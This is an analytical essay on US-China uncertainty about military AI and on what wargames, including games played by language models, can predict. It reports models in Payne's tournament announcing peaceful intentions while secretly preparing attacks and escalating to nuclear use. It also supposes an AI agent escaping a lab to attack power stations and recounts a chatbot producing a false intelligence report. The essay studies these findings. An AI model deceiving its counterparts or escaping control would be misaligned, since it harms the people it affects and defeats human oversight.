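| METR | June 2025 | Length of task a model can finish alone | DeepSeek's models of mid-2025 resembled the best models of late 2024 |
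| Stanford AI Index | February 2025 | Users' votes on chatbot answers | 1.7%, down from 9.3% in January 2024 |
| Sacks | June 2025 | AI models, by his own judgment | 3 to 6 months |
| Bessent | November 2026 | China's own AI chips | "Probably many years" |

These figures are compatible. A company can train a good model on smuggled, stockpiled or rented foreign chips while its own country's chip industry is years behind. Users who ask a chatbot for a recipe may not notice a difference in quality that matters a lot in software engineering. The model estimates all date from early 2026 or before, and the models have changed since.

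Even an accurate estimate of the lag in months doesn't show how much weaker the follower is. Suppose the length of task that the best models can finish doubles every four months. A country seven months behind could then finish tasks only about 30% as long as the leader's. If the length doubled once a year, the figure would be about 67%. All of these comparisons also use models that outsiders can test, so they don't cover what either country's laboratories are holding back or how either army uses AI, which is what CSIS left its players uncertain about.

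In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised Washington by releasing R1, a model that reasoned about as well as some of the best American ones. DeepSeek had said that the final training run of R1's base model cost about $5.6 million. Many people took this for the whole cost, although it excluded earlier research and experiments. On 27 January the American chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, a one-day record. The investor Marc Andreessen compared the release to Sputnik, and President Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry but also said that cheaper AI could be a good thing.

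Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, read the same evidence differently. He wrote that month that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, at a lower but not startlingly low cost, and that falling costs were normal. He was hardly neutral, since his company competes with DeepSeek and he was arguing for stricter chip controls, but his estimate is close to what Epoch AI found a year later.

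The government's reaction was economic. Members of Congress proposed to ban DeepSeek from government devices, and officials investigated whether the company had obtained forbidden chips. In April 2025 the administration restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules, and in July it allowed them again. None of this was military escalation, and DeepSeek's effect is difficult to separate from that of the trade war already under way.

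DeepSeek also supplied most of the missing information by publishing R1's weights, which let American engineers run and test the model within days, whereas the missile gap had lasted about four years. China would not publish the weights of a model built for air defence.

### What Washington and Beijing have told each other

The two governments have made some promises about military AI. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The promise was narrow, and they probably gave up little by making it, since neither country was thought to want a machine to make that decision. It also included no way to check compliance.

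The United States and China, whose officials had met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, resumed talks under Trump. On 24 September 2026, China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first AI dialogue within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the White House account in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November.

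It isn't clear whether this dialogue met on time. On 11 November the direct line for serious incidents was still a plan. Bessent expected a dialogue in Shenzhen to create it and to share methods of testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails", but he gave no details of what these would be or when anyone would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). News accounts of the summit describe what the two leaders said to each other but do not report a separate session of officials or a working incident line.

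Bessent also said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Such an agreement would go well beyond the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, but VOA found no mention of it in any written statement from the talks. As quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua said only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should ensure "that AI remains under human control".

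Bessent's wording changed within one interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". In the crisis over the strait, the first version would prevent Belmar's software from putting the missile batteries on alert by itself. The last would allow it, because raising an alert does not launch an operation, even though it might be enough to make Arvia strike first. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it. So for now, either government could agree to it without intending to comply.

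An incident channel may be more useful than the pledge, even though governments can also easily lie on it. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory and attacked American power stations, both governments would want Washington to know quickly that Beijing did not order the attack. But a guilty government would say the same thing, and a government in a crisis may not pick up the phone. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

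Meanwhile the competition has continued. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with competition, but a Chinese official trying to judge American intentions would surely consider both the understanding and the chip restrictions.

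### A false report about a Chinese ship

The closest thing to a publicly reported AI crisis between the United States and China came in the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran. An intelligence report circulating in the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Officials then found that a chatbot had helped to produce the report and had got the cargo wrong. The incident involved no uncertainty about the rival's AI. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported it for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

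An analyst in US Special Operations Command had given the chatbot secret intercepts and public information, including details from the ship's manifest. The analyst then used AI again to turn the chatbot's answer into a standard intelligence report, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. This second step may have done as much harm as the first. Readers are likely to question a rough chatbot answer, but officers who received the finished report treated it like any other intelligence.

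Four of CNN's anonymous sources said the military had moved to intercept the ship, and two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board while aircraft were already in the air, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is a source's opinion. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used, and the Pentagon did not comment.

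China's AI played no part in this. The officers were too sure of a false result from their own side's software, which is the false-certainty problem. They were helped by a second look at the evidence, and would not have been helped by knowing everything about China's military AI.

Intelligence agencies can make this kind of mistake without AI. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships followed it for weeks, until an inspection in a Saudi port found none. The two governments had time to argue and arrange the inspection. In 2026, by CNN's account, armed Americans were preparing to board before anybody had checked the source. One of CNN's sources said that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster". The comparison with the *Yinhe* gives that remark some support, though two cases are weak evidence.

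### The cases nobody remembers

Historians write about the missile gap, Able Archer and Iraq because something alarming happened. When a government knows little about a rival's new weapon and nothing comes of it, few historians study the case. Suppose that 100 governments have been in this position, and that ten of them had a war or a serious scare and 90 had neither. If historians study 80% of the dramatic cases and 5% of the quiet ones, they will cover eight dramatic cases and four or five quiet ones. A reader would conclude that ignorance usually leads to trouble, although it did so in only ten of the 100 cases.

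American leaders held back from attacking China's nuclear programme in 1964, although they had poor intelligence about it and feared what it would become. In 1963 and 1964 officials discussed attacking China's nuclear facilities before it could build a bomb, as William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson recount in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). In August 1964 intelligence agencies recognised a test site in satellite photographs but thought a test before the end of the year was unlikely. One State Department study had argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify a war. In September President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China exploded its first bomb on 16 October.

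The three famous cases also all involve a government that overestimated a threat, but governments underestimate threats too. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, and the Soviets tested one the following month. American ignorance caused no crisis before the test because the Americans did not know there was anything to fear. A state that underrates its rival's AI may look calm for the same reason, and a list of scares and wars will leave out such cases.

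One remedy is to include the attacks that leaders considered and rejected. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps did this for the years 1941 to 2000 in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010). They found that states were more likely to attack a country's nuclear programme, or to seriously consider it, if they had recently fought that country, if it was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policy interests. Researchers could add a measure of how much each potential attacker knew about the programme and see whether the worst-informed governments were the most or the least likely to strike.

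Nobody can yet make such a list for AI. The public learned about the Chinese ship only because several people talked to CNN months later, and a government would guard its estimates of a rival's military AI at least as closely. A near miss over a rival's AI could already have happened without outsiders hearing of it.

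## How far games can predict what leaders will do

Forecasters usually improve by comparing their predictions with what happened. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) notes that this barely works for nuclear war, because only a handful of crises since 1945 have made nuclear use even remotely plausible. It would take more than 200 crises to tell whether the chance of nuclear use in each was 1% or 3%. The same shortage makes it hard to check whether wargame players behave as leaders would.

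A real case from 2019 provides a rough check on Lin-Greenberg's drone game. In June of that year Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone. President Trump approved strikes, then called them off, saying that the expected deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. His final decision fits the game, in which no team that lost a drone recommended strikes. But the players acted as advisers, and several of Trump's senior advisers had favoured striking, so the game did not match their recommendations.

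Lin-Greenberg and colleagues advise game designers to aim for realism instead of prediction, and think games are better at explaining why something happened than at forecasting it. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, thinks they understate what games can do. A single game can't forecast a war, but if researchers run a well-designed experiment many times, the results should change our estimate of how likely one thing is to cause another, which is a probabilistic prediction. Governments also read wargame reports mainly because they hope to learn what leaders might do.

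### Nobody dies in a game

Players who order a nuclear strike face no real consequences, and even a designer who shows them the simulated results cannot make them feel responsible for millions of deaths. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues reply that games still resemble real decisions more closely than surveys do, because players are immersed in the crisis, argue with one another and face the results of their choices in the game. Tecott accepts that games may be better than surveys, but doubts that they are good enough.

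Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, used both a game and a survey to test whether people are more likely to use nuclear weapons if they have "tailored" ones, such as low-yield warheads, as well as the usual large ones. In the survey, having tailored weapons significantly increased escalation. In 425 online games of SIGNAL, it raised the odds of nuclear use by only 2%, which was not statistically significant. The two methods gave different answers, and there is no real nuclear war to check them against.

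Their published coefficients also imply that players used nuclear weapons in about 73% of the games without tailored weapons. Michaels (2024), in *Politically unthinkable?*, asks why nuclear weapons are used in scenarios but have not been used in practice since 1945, and suggests that scenarios leave out how politically difficult it is to use them. A SIGNAL player has no voters or generals to persuade and is trying for the highest score.

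Defenders of experimental games can reply that they care about differences between groups, not about how often players use nuclear weapons. If low stakes make everyone more aggressive, the comparison between groups may still be right, but the size of the difference may not carry over to real crises. Suppose that ignorance of a rival's AI doubles the odds of a major attack. In a game where 70% of informed players attack, 82% of uninformed players would, a gap of 12 percentage points. In a real crisis where 2% of informed leaders would attack, about 4% of uninformed leaders would, a gap of 2 points. Even this assumes that the doubling applies equally to people who fear real retaliation.

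### Officials, students and Americans

Researchers disagree about how much it matters who plays. Reddie and Goldblum recruited many of their players through a university laboratory and Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs. They found that overall nuclear use barely varied with how many players in a game had a degree, knew about nuclear issues or had worked in national security. They also cite the political scientist Joshua Kertzer, who found little quantitative evidence that elites and the public behave differently.

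There were some exceptions. Each additional player with a national security background raised the odds that someone in the game would use a high-yield nuclear weapon by about 40%. Players who said they knew about nuclear issues seemed less likely to use nuclear weapons first, but the evidence for this was weak. Reddie and Goldblum tested many such relationships, so one or two could easily be due to chance. In slides for ISODARCO (2024), an international school on disarmament, Reddie still listed the difference between elite and non-elite play as an open question.

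"Elite" also covers a wide range of people. A retired colonel and a president have both worked in national security, but the colonel has never had to decide whether to start a war, or had to win an election afterward. Very few people have made such decisions, and most of them are unlikely to take part in a wargame.

The players' nationality is a more serious problem for questions about AI. Most players in the larger expert games have been American or have seen the crisis from an American point of view. These games may show how people in Washington would react to a Chinese system they didn't understand, but they can't show how officials in Beijing would react to an American one, although a crisis could start with either reaction.

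Online games can reach more countries. *Tracing House Advisory Committee Meeting* (Letchford, Booth and colleagues, 2021) reports that SIGNAL collected data from more than 1,000 players around the world. But a Chinese student playing in a web browser may have little in common with a member of China's Central Military Commission. Designers seem to have to choose between many players from many countries and a few senior players from a single country.

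### Groups that talk themselves into agreement

Players who discuss a crisis tend to move towards the same view, which is partly realistic because cabinets do the same. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues count interaction between players as one of the strengths of games. A survey that questions officials separately would miss a defence minister persuading the rest of the cabinet.

Discussion can also make a small effect look large. Suppose that half of informed players favour a heavy strike, that ignorance of the rival's AI raises this to 60%, and that five-person teams decide by majority vote. About 68% of the ignorant teams would choose the heavy strike, compared with half of the informed ones, so a 10-point difference between individuals becomes an 18-point difference between teams. The larger figure would be the right one for real leaders if they also followed the majority, but a president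 can overrule his advisers, as Trump did over the drone.

If researchers record each player's view before the discussion, they can tell whether a briefing influenced everyone slightly or one persuasive player strongly.

### Menus, scripts and the last round

A menu of options makes answers easy to compare, but it may suggest steps the players would never have considered. Reddie and colleagues ask whether games with menus produce the same results as games in which players can propose anything, but they don't answer the question. It would be fairly easy to test by giving half the teams a menu and the other half a blank page.

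Scripts cause a different problem. In the US-China game described in *Human vs. Machine*, players first decide how the US Navy may use a new AI weapon. In the second move, the president uses it regardless of what they recommended, and it misfires and kills Chinese sailors. Even teams that argued against using the weapon then have to respond to the accident. The script ensures that every team faces the same accident, but it removes the link between what players decide and what happens next, which is supposed to make games better than surveys.

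Live opponents restore that connection but bring other distortions. Reddie and colleagues describe Island Intercept, a game about the South China Sea in which players represent the United States and China and an umpire rolls dice to decide the outcome of cyber operations. Players may act out a caricature of Beijing instead of thinking through its position. Tecott adds that umpires often work under time pressure, have their own teaching or research aims, and sometimes steer a game in the direction they want. The researchers follow Island Intercept with a survey experiment, which at least lets them check whether the game's findings hold without the umpire.

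Small details of a game's rules can also affect its results. SIGNAL lasts a fixed number of rounds, and players know that nobody can retaliate after the last one, whereas a real crisis has no announced final round. When Reddie and Goldblum left the last round out of their analysis, the estimated effect of tailored weapons on the odds of nuclear use went from a 2% increase to a 24% increase. Neither figure was statistically significant. Even with 425 games, the first estimate is compatible with anything from a 33% fall in the odds to a 57% rise, so the change may be mostly noise. For a later game about cyber deterrence, Letchford and colleagues planned to keep players uncertain about when it would end.

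### Can language models play instead?

Expert players are expensive, which makes language models tempting substitutes, but the idea of replacing human players is old. Emery (2021), in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, describes how mathematicians and social scientists at RAND argued over the study of nuclear war in the early 1950s, when RAND staff created the first political-military simulations. *Human vs. Machine* cites Emery's history for the finding that early computer players were more "rational" than people but also used nuclear weapons more.

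*Human vs. Machine* directly tests whether models can stand in for people by giving both the same crisis. An earlier version had 107 human players, and the current one has 214 in 48 teams. They advised the president in a fictional 2026 confrontation between a US aircraft carrier group and many small Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. The researchers varied whether the AI weapon was accurate and whether its crew was well trained. After the misfire, they told some teams that China wanted to escalate and others that it wanted to preserve the status quo.

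The researchers then had three OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024 simulate whole teams, including their discussions. They ran 80 simulated games for each version of the set-up and gave the simulated players backgrounds drawn from the first 107 people. A match in the last column means only that the model and the humans did not choose an action at significantly different rates.

| Players | Effect of AI weapon's accuracy | Effect of crew training | Effect of China's posture | Actions matching humans |
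|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | None found | None found | Yes | |
| GPT-3.5 | None found | Yes | Yes | 16 of 21 |
| GPT-4 | None found | None found | Yes | 10 of 21 |
| GPT-4o | None found | None found | Yes | 9 of 21 |

Information about China's intentions changed what human players did, but information about their own side's AI had no measurable effect. With about 24 teams in each group, though, the game would reliably detect only a very large effect, such as one that raised the share of teams choosing an action from 30% to about 70%.

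GPT-4 and GPT-4o matched people on fewer actions than the older GPT-3.5 did, so a more capable model isn't necessarily a better substitute for people. All three models were more likely than people to hold fire unless fired upon. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon choose targets automatically, so they weren't simply more or less aggressive than people. When the researchers added the president's priorities to the briefing, including his wish to avoid escalation, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often. This may be because the president's first priority was to protect American lives.

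The model simulated the players' discussions less well than their decisions. The researchers describe a "farcical harmony" in which players rarely disagreed. Telling the model that the players were pacifists rather than aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, so it is a poor tool for studying how a cabinet's composition affects a crisis.

Running more simulations would not correct a difference between the choices of simulated and human teams. Suppose 40% of human teams would choose a strike, but 60% of simulated teams would. An estimate from 48 human teams would typically be off by about seven percentage points. With 10,000 simulated games, chance would move the estimate by only about half a point, but it would still be about 20 points above the human figure.

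Models could nevertheless be useful if they are wrong by the same amount in every treatment. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) offers some support for this, based on 320 games between copies of four models. War broke out in 65% of ordinary games and 42.5% of games in which the players could communicate. When the players knew the game would last exactly ten periods, every game ended in war, an extreme version of the last-round problem in SIGNAL. Communication made war less common and a known end made it more common for all four models, even though the overall rate of war depended strongly on the model. GPT-5 went to war in 96% of its games, and the other three in about 64% on average. The study does not show whether human players would respond in the same direction.

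Wording can also determine whether a model takes part at all. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models on the same nuclear decision in different languages. Several refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part when the same choice was a move in an academic game. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research showing that models are sensitive to prompt format and unreliable at choosing from multiple-choice lists, which is a particular worry for wargames where players choose from a menu.

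### Payne's tournament

The most alarming results come from the tournament in *AI Arms and Influence*, which Payne published in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intended move and secretly chose its actual one. It chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, which were shown as descriptions without numbers.

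At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). According to Panda and Reddie, 76% of the games included threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model accommodated its rival or withdrew, although models sometimes reduced the violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance.

Deadlines strongly affected who won. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but three quarters of those with deadlines, in which it became much more willing to use nuclear weapons. Anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have thought it passive. These win rates are rough because each comes from between four and eight games.

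Some of the escalation came from the design. One of the two countries had a leader described as tolerant of risk, and the software occasionally replaced a model's move with a more violent one to imitate accidents. Only the model whose move was replaced was told that it was an accident. This is realistic in a crisis, but it makes 95% a poor estimate of what the models would do on their own. Payne says that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

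The simulated border dispute that Dustin League and William Dawson described in War on the Rocks on 3 September 2026 went very differently. The models playing it could write any move they liked, and they kept finding ways out of the crisis until League and Dawson told one side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. Before that instruction, the models had gone no further than some nuclear demonstrations.

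Panda and Reddie blame models' training data, which they think contains much more writing about coercion and nuclear strategy than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson suspect the objectives that designers give the players, but they did too few runs to settle the question. Payne's menu of options could also be responsible.

Games with human players give some support to the idea that objectives matter. People competing for points in SIGNAL used nuclear weapons in most games. In Schneider and colleagues' cyber game, where cabinets responded to an invasion, no team used them in the first crisis and only 9% did in the second. The players and rules differed in many other ways, but people's willingness to use nuclear weapons evidently varies widely between games. A high rate of nuclear use among models therefore doesn't prove that models are more warlike than people.

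The results also go out of date quickly because companies often replace their models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* reports that a 2025 study of 12 models, including Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and o1, found escalation similar to that of five older models. This suggests some continuity between generations, but League and Dawson's peaceful runs suggest that changing the game can still change the result.

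### What "military AI" meant in 2023

Games with human players also become outdated as AI changes. CSIS ran its experiment in early 2023, months after the release of ChatGPT. Its players discussed Purple's AI mainly as software for combining data, giving warning and advising leaders. By 2026 an American analyst had used a chatbot to write a false intelligence report, and RAND was asking players what to do about a Chinese system that could rewrite software by itself.

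This matters most for the unknown group, which had to imagine what Purple might have. The known group had a description of Purple's AI, which would mean much the same to players today. In the unknown group, a player in 2023 might have pictured faster targeting, whereas a player today might picture thousands of software agents attacking power stations. An organiser could therefore reuse the original briefing word for word and still give the unknown group a different treatment.

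That could change the result, because in the bargaining model Arvia holds out longer when it believes strong AI would make a bigger difference to Belmar's chances. Players who know just as little about a rival's AI as before can therefore behave differently if they believe AI has become more powerful.

If a new game failed to reproduce the CSIS result, researchers wouldn't know whether the original was a fluke or AI had changed. To help tell which, they could give some teams the old briefing with an explicit list of what AI could do in 2023, and give others the same briefing with an updated list. They should also ask players in the unknown groups to write down what AI they imagine the rival has.

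### A rival who expects the patrol

If games did reveal a reliable pattern, such as governments sending patrol aircraft whenever they don't understand a rival's AI, the rival could prepare for the aircraft. In the earlier example, software-controlled missile batteries respond to a patrol within two minutes 90% of the time, and batteries that wait for an officer do so 10% of the time. If Arvia thinks both arrangements are equally likely and sees a slow response, it should conclude there is only a 10% chance that software is in control.

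Belmar can spoil this test by adding a delay. If it delays the software's response on half of the flights that would otherwise trigger a fast one, Arvia should put the chance of software control at 38% after a slow response. If Belmar always adds the delay, the chance is 53%, so Arvia learns almost nothing from the flight. An Arvian cabinet that doesn't suspect a trick will still put the chance at 10%, and would have been better off not sending the aircraft.

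A rival could exploit other habits just as easily. The unknown group in the CSIS game preferred to destroy weapons because it couldn't find the important parts of Purple's decision-making. A rival that expected this could put out decoy launchers. If leaders respond to uncertainty by holding back, a rival could hide its AI and take a small island. If they respond with a medium-sized probe, the rival could prepare a reaction that makes its forces look stronger or weaker than they are.

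Governments have long staged activities for foreign spies to see. A study by the US Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) finds that planners of Cold War nuclear exercises often meant them to send a deterrent message. Each side watched the other's exercises but misjudged its rival's capabilities and intentions. A rival can also draw the wrong conclusion from staged evidence, so Belmar's trick could backfire. A deliberately slow response might convince Arvia that the batteries were unprepared and tempt it to attack.

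Games can include this kind of deception if the rival is free to respond. SIGNAL players can bluff by placing markers where they don't intend to act. In Payne's tournament, the models often announced peaceful intentions while preparing to attack, and one wrote that its rival "may interpret our signal as weakness, which we can exploit". In the CSIS game, Purple followed a script and could not learn from the players' habits, so the experiment shows how people behaved towards a rival that wasn't trying to exploit them.

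Publishing a result can also change the behaviour it describes. Chinese and American officers can both read the CSIS report, and the Carnegie study notes evidence that leaders' estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation influence what they do. If officials came to believe that ignorance of a rival's AI leads to heavier strikes, they might spend more on intelligence, or they might expect a heavy strike and attack first.

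### What a game can establish

A single game can show that people like the players might reason in a certain way. CSIS showed that experienced officials who can't find the important parts of a rival's AI may argue for heavy strikes to end a war. Schneider and colleagues found that some teams responded to a weakness in their command system by giving up control over launches. Planners who had never thought of these arguments can now prepare for a minister who makes them, but a game can't show how often real ministers would do so.

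A randomised game with enough independent groups can also show that a change in the briefing changed how those players behaved in that scenario. To apply the finding to a real cabinet, researchers have to assume that the differences between the game and the real world don't cancel or reverse the effect. They can test parts of that assumption by varying the game, for example by using American or Asian players, free-form moves or a menu, and a scripted or live opponent. If groups that knew little about the rival's AI attacked more forcefully in every version, the result would be much harder to attribute to any one of those design choices. However many games researchers ran, some doubt would remain about whether people would behave the same way in a real crisis.
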